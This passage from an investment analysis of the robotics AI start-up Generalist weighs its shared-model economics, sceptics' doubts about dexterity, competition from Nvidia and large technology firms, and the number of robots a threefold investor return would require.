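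A shared model would spread the cost of development across more robots. Suppose Generalist spends $200 million a year on data, training and research. With 1,000 robots in use, that comes to $200,000 per robot a year, which few customers could pay, but with 100,000 it falls to $2,000. A robot maker that trains a model only for its own machines has to recover the whole cost from those machines.

Generalist has many possible partners. Sacra cites a count of 944 service robot producers from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, and most of them probably can't afford a data operation like Generalist's. Sacra also sees a market in repairing and refurbishing returned goods, where each item arrives in a different condition. Programmed arms handle that variation poorly, so Generalist would face less competition from existing automation. If an hour of robot data is enough for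 a new task, medium-sized manufacturers could also afford Generalist's models.

Florence also told Forbes that robotics is close to its "ChatGPT moment" and compared GEN-1's improvisation with people's first experiments with GPT-3. If he is right, investors who wait for proven sales will pay far more. Physical Intelligence's investors have already seen prices rise this way.

The size of the market is the least useful part of the case, because Generalist can sell only where a robot arm can do the job for less than a person, and it will receive only part of the saving. The argument about shared costs is much better, but it depends on each new installation needing less of the company's staff time.

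Some of the investors' statements also go beyond the evidence. Like the GEN-0 post, boldstart overstates Generalist's progress on data by writing that it has "solved the data problem". Toews calls GEN-1 the first robot model to reach "real-world commercial viability". Particle's *Generalist AI Raises $400 Million and Reaches $2 Billion Valuation* more cautiously describes the funding as a way to move GEN-1 towards early commercial use for simple tasks.

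### The sceptics' case

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that current methods will produce dexterous robots. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while companies mostly train their robots on pictures of hands at work. Speech and image models succeeded partly because engineers already had good ways to record sound and light, but Brooks argues that engineers have no comparable way to record touch.

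Brooks mainly criticizes humanoids that learn to use human-like hands from video. His criticism applies less to Generalist because its devices measure movement directly and many of its tasks need only a pincer. Physical Intelligence's robots have also done better without force sensors than at least one expert expected. But Brooks's argument would still matter for jobs such as seating a stiff connector, where two attempts can look the same but feel different. If he is right, Generalist could have a useful product for packing and folding but never reach most of the market that Toews describes.

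Robot hands have continued to improve since the essay. Koetsier, in *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*, calls them one of the least solved problems in robotics but says this is changing fast. He describes a Genesis AI demonstration in which robot hands cracked eggs, taped wires and solved a Rubik's cube, "supposedly" without human control. The demonstration partly answers Brooks, but it doesn't show how often the hands fail.

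Even some venture investors urge patience. 中财网 reports industry warnings that a shortage of training data could put fully general robot models several years away, and Ken Goldberg shares that view. A delay lowers investors' annual return even if the technology eventually works. An investment that triples in five years returns about 25% a year, but one that takes twelve years to triple returns less than 10%.

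These companies spend heavily. Sacra expects Generalist's finances to resemble those of an AI laboratory with an operations business attached, because Generalist pays for data collection, computing and engineers who install robots. Physical Intelligence's co-founder Lachy Groom has said his company has no timetable for selling its technology and "no limit" to how much money it could use, according to Claw Times. Generalist is at least trying to sell GEN-1, but it may have to match its rivals' spending on training.

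Large technology companies could also make the model cheap or give it away. Sacra notes that Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics through the cloud, so it can reach customers without arranging each installation. Amazon, a major buyer of warehouse robots, took in the team and models of the start-up Covariant and now develops its own models. In early December, the AIAIAI.FYI news feed *Robotics & physical AI* carried a Financial Times report that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were also entering robotics.

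A robot model can quickly become a commodity. Multiverse Computing, for example, shrank Physical Intelligence's π0.5 by 60% to run on a small Nvidia computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Multiverse says one of its versions scored 30.8% on a public benchmark, versus 20.5% for the original. Generalist has kept its models private, which makes them harder to copy this way, but customers can still compare its price with that of a free model.

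Robot makers such as Figure and 1X are a threat for a different reason. They design the body and the model together, so they can add touch sensors or palm cameras when the model needs them. Generalist controls its own gripper but depends on other companies for the arm. Sacra also sees an advantage for Generalist in this arrangement, because a customer whose model works with many makes of arm is not tied to one manufacturer.

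### Nvidia's several roles

Nvidia has invested in Generalist, competes with it and is likely to supply it. Nvidia's GR00T robot models are openly available, and it has released a reference design for a humanoid robot, with software. SiliconANGLE takes the investment as a hint that Generalist will use Nvidia's chips.

If the $400 million has to last three years, the company can spend about $133 million a year. If 40 employees cost $500,000 each a year and the company records 10,000 hours of data a week at $50 an hour, staff and data would cost about $46 million a year. That would leave $87 million, or 65% of the annual total, for computing and everything else. If all of that went to renting chips at $2.50 an hour each, the company could run about 4,000 around the clock. If the chips were Nvidia's, part of the investors' money would return to Nvidia through the cloud companies that buy them.

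Nvidia's investment is weak evidence that Generalist will beat its rivals, because Nvidia has also backed Genesis and Figure and can sell chips to whichever company succeeds. Nvidia's open models also help it by encouraging more people to build robots. Sacra thinks the conflict between Nvidia and Generalist could turn into a partnership in which Generalist's model runs on Nvidia's hardware and uses its simulation tools. That would help Generalist reach customers but give Nvidia, a competitor, more influence over Generalist's costs.

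### What a threefold return would take

A rough example shows how large a business the June price requires. The June investors paid $400 million, so a threefold return is $1.2 billion. Their stake will have shrunk by then. Assume that the August deal cut it to 18.7% and that later rounds dilute it by another quarter:

18.7% × 0.75 = 14.0%

value needed = $1.2 billion ÷ 0.140 = about $8.6 billion

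If investors then value Generalist at ten times its yearly revenue, it would need revenue of about $860 million a year. That multiple is generous for a company with heavy operating costs but possible if it is growing fast. At a yearly fee of $10,000 per robot, Generalist would need 86,000 robots to bring in that revenue.

Whether a customer would pay $10,000 depends on reliability. Suppose a robot does the work of one employee who costs $50,000 a year, and the arm, gripper and maintenance cost $20,000 a year. At GEN-1's folding speed and a 99% success rate, one helper could look after ten robots at most, which adds $5,000 per robot. The customer saves $25,000 before Generalist's fee and $15,000 after it. At a 95% success rate, one helper could look after only two robots, which adds $25,000 per robot. The saving before the fee falls to $5,000, so the customer would lose money after paying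 it. Running the robot for a second shift increases the saving in both cases, because the same arm replaces more labour.

The number of robots changes greatly with the fee and with how investors value each dollar of revenue:

| Yearly fee per robot | Value is 5 times revenue | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 343,000 robots | 171,000 | 86,000 |
| $10,000 | 171,000 | 86,000 | 43,000 |
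| $20,000 | 86,000 | 43,000 | 21,000 |

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. The 86,000 robots in the middle case equal 16% of that total. If Generalist signed them up over five years, it would need about 17,000 a year, or 3% of the 2024 total.

Generalist's share of the robots it could realistically supply would need to be higher. China accounted for about 295,000 of the robots installed in 2024, and an American start-up may struggle to sell there. Outside China, 17,000 a year is about 7% of installations, and many of those robots do welding and other jobs that programmed arms already do well. But the federation also counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation, and if Generalist could put its model on existing arms, it would need less than 2% of them.

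These numbers are ambitious but not absurd for one company, and harder for several to reach at once. Physical Intelligence, Skild, Genesis and Generalist are together valued at $31.5 billion. To triple that value on the same assumptions about fees and revenue, they would need about 945,000 robots, even without further dilution. That is more than the number of industrial robots installed in 2024, so some of these investors will probably be disappointed unless robots spread far beyond the jobs they do now.

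A threefold return is also too low a target if failure is likely. If Generalist had a one-in-three chance of reaching it and would otherwise be worth nothing, the June investors would only break even on average. To average a threefold return at those odds, they would need to get back nine times their money if the company succeeded. Generalist would then have to be worth almost $26 billion, with about 257,000 robots each bringing in $10,000 a year.

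The June investors might triple their money on paper much sooner. Physical Intelligence's valuation had passed $8.6 billion by May, and another investor could value Generalist at the same price before it has thousands of robots in use. To turn that gain into cash, the June investors would have to sell their shares privately or wait for Generalist to be acquired or go public. Robotics companies can go public, as the robot maker Agility has on Nasdaq, but public investors would see Generalist's revenue and costs before deciding what to pay.
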